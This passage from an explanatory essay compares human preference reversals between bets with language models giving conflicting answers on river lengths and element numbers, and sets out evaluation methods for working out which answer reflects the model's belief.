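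If both error rates are below one half, errors move the two shares towards 50% but can't put them on opposite sides of it. In all three experiments, the shares were on opposite sides. The 51.0% in the first experiment is so close to half that those students might have been choosing almost at random, but they rated their preferences at 2.94 on average on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong).

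The same test could work for language models. Chemical elements would suit it, because the more famous of two elements usually has the lower atomic number. Suppose a model gives the more famous element the higher atomic number in 25% of pairs when it states each number separately, but in 60% when it compares the two elements directly. Random errors around a single set of opinions couldn't produce both figures, provided errors are about equally likely whichever element is more famous.

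Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. One student said he had considered the odds when choosing but not when setting his price. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found a similar reversal with delayed payments, where people tended to choose the earlier payment but put a higher value on the later one.

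In models too, the form of the question seems to determine which information affects the answer. But the students' tasks had no correct answer, because the two bets were worth about the same on average and both the odds and the winnings are good reasons to prefer one. A river's length doesn't depend on its fame, so at least one of the model's conflicting answers is wrong. The students also had all the relevant information in front of them for both tasks, whereas a model has to recall the lengths. Its conflicting answers may therefore come from a failure of memory or processing that has no counterpart in the experiment with bets.

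### Testing the positions

Rewording the questions shows whether either answer is stable. If only one of the two stays the same across rewordings, it is the better candidate for the model's belief. If both stay the same, as in the example, the evaluator needs to look at other behavior.

The two answers can lead to different advice when a user is planning a trip. Suppose the user has seven days, paddles 50 km a day, and says that only one of the two rivers is short enough to travel from end to end. If the model relies on its stated lengths, A takes six days and B takes eight, so it should recommend A. If it relies on its comparison instead, it should recommend B as the shorter river.

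The choice of task can decide the result, however. Asking which river to choose resembles a comparison question, while asking how much food to pack for each river resembles a question about length. An evaluator should therefore use a range of tasks and fit, for each one,

log-odds of acting as if B is longer = α + βc + γv

Here c is the log-odds of B in the comparison question, and v is the log of the ratio of B's stated length to A's, which is ln(400/300) = 0.29 in the example. If β is large and γ is near zero in nearly all tasks, the comparison is the better candidate for the model's belief. The reverse result would favour the recalled values. If some tasks follow the comparison and others follow the recalled values, the access table describes the model best.

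Written reasoning complicates this test. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then sampled several probability judgments after each piece. Which piece of reasoning the model had written accounted for about half of the variation in its judgments on a case. A belief may therefore hold only within one conversation, and a trip plan written after the model has listed both lengths may not show what the model believes in general.

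An evaluator can also point out the conflict and see which answer the model gives up. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, three changed theirs only after the researchers showed how someone could exploit the inconsistency to keep taking their points, and two refused to change anything. A model may give up whichever answer the evaluator questions, so the evaluator should challenge the comparison in half of the conversations and the lengths in the other half, and also challenge some answers that don't conflict.

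A correction made in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next, but Hase and colleagues made lasting corrections by changing the models' weights. After they corrected a wrong answer, the model's agreement between that answer and its answers to other wordings of the question rose from 61% to 95% in one dataset and from 25% to 85% in the other. They conclude that a correction can create a fairly consistent belief where there was none before. Consistency after a correction is therefore poor evidence of what the model believed earlier.

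The evaluator can also compare the answers by confidence, estimating one probability from repeated comparisons and another from repeated samples of the two lengths.

| Comparisons: A is longer | Sampled lengths: B is longer | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | The model believes that A is longer |
| 55% | 95% | The model believes that B is longer |
| 55% | 55% | The model has no clear belief |
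| 95% | 95% | The model's information is divided |

Asking the model how likely it is that A is longer would be less informative, because that is another comparison question. Confidence also may not show which answer is the model's belief. Among students who chose the safer bet, those who then priced the other bet higher had given their preference about the same strength rating as those who priced the bets consistently (3.10 and 3.06).

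Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behavior alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Researchers can pay people to report their beliefs accurately, but a model can't receive money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend examining internal representations and checking whether the model uses them, for instance by changing one stored length as described earlier. Smolin and Wilder's later results suggest that behavior is more informative, at least for capable models. For those models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance they got from all the other answers together.

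### Recognizing an answer without producing it

A model may recognize a correct answer that it can't produce. Attia and Chudziak cite evidence that a model asked about a learned relation in reverse can fail to state the answer but still pick it from a list. This matters for the river case because the comparison question supplies both possible answers, while the length question requires the model to produce a number.

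An evaluator can make the two tasks more alike by offering candidate lengths, for example by asking whether A is about 300 km or about 450 km long. If the model chooses 450 km instead of the 300 km it stated earlier, and still accepts 400 km for B, these lengths agree with its comparison and the conflict disappears. The conflict remains if the model keeps to 300 km for A and 400 km for B.

As controls for this test, the evaluator should offer the numbers in both orders and include a similar choice for B, in case the model tends to pick the second option or the larger number. Lehmann and colleagues asked models to produce values but not to choose between candidates, so we can't tell from their results how many of the contradictions would disappear under this test.
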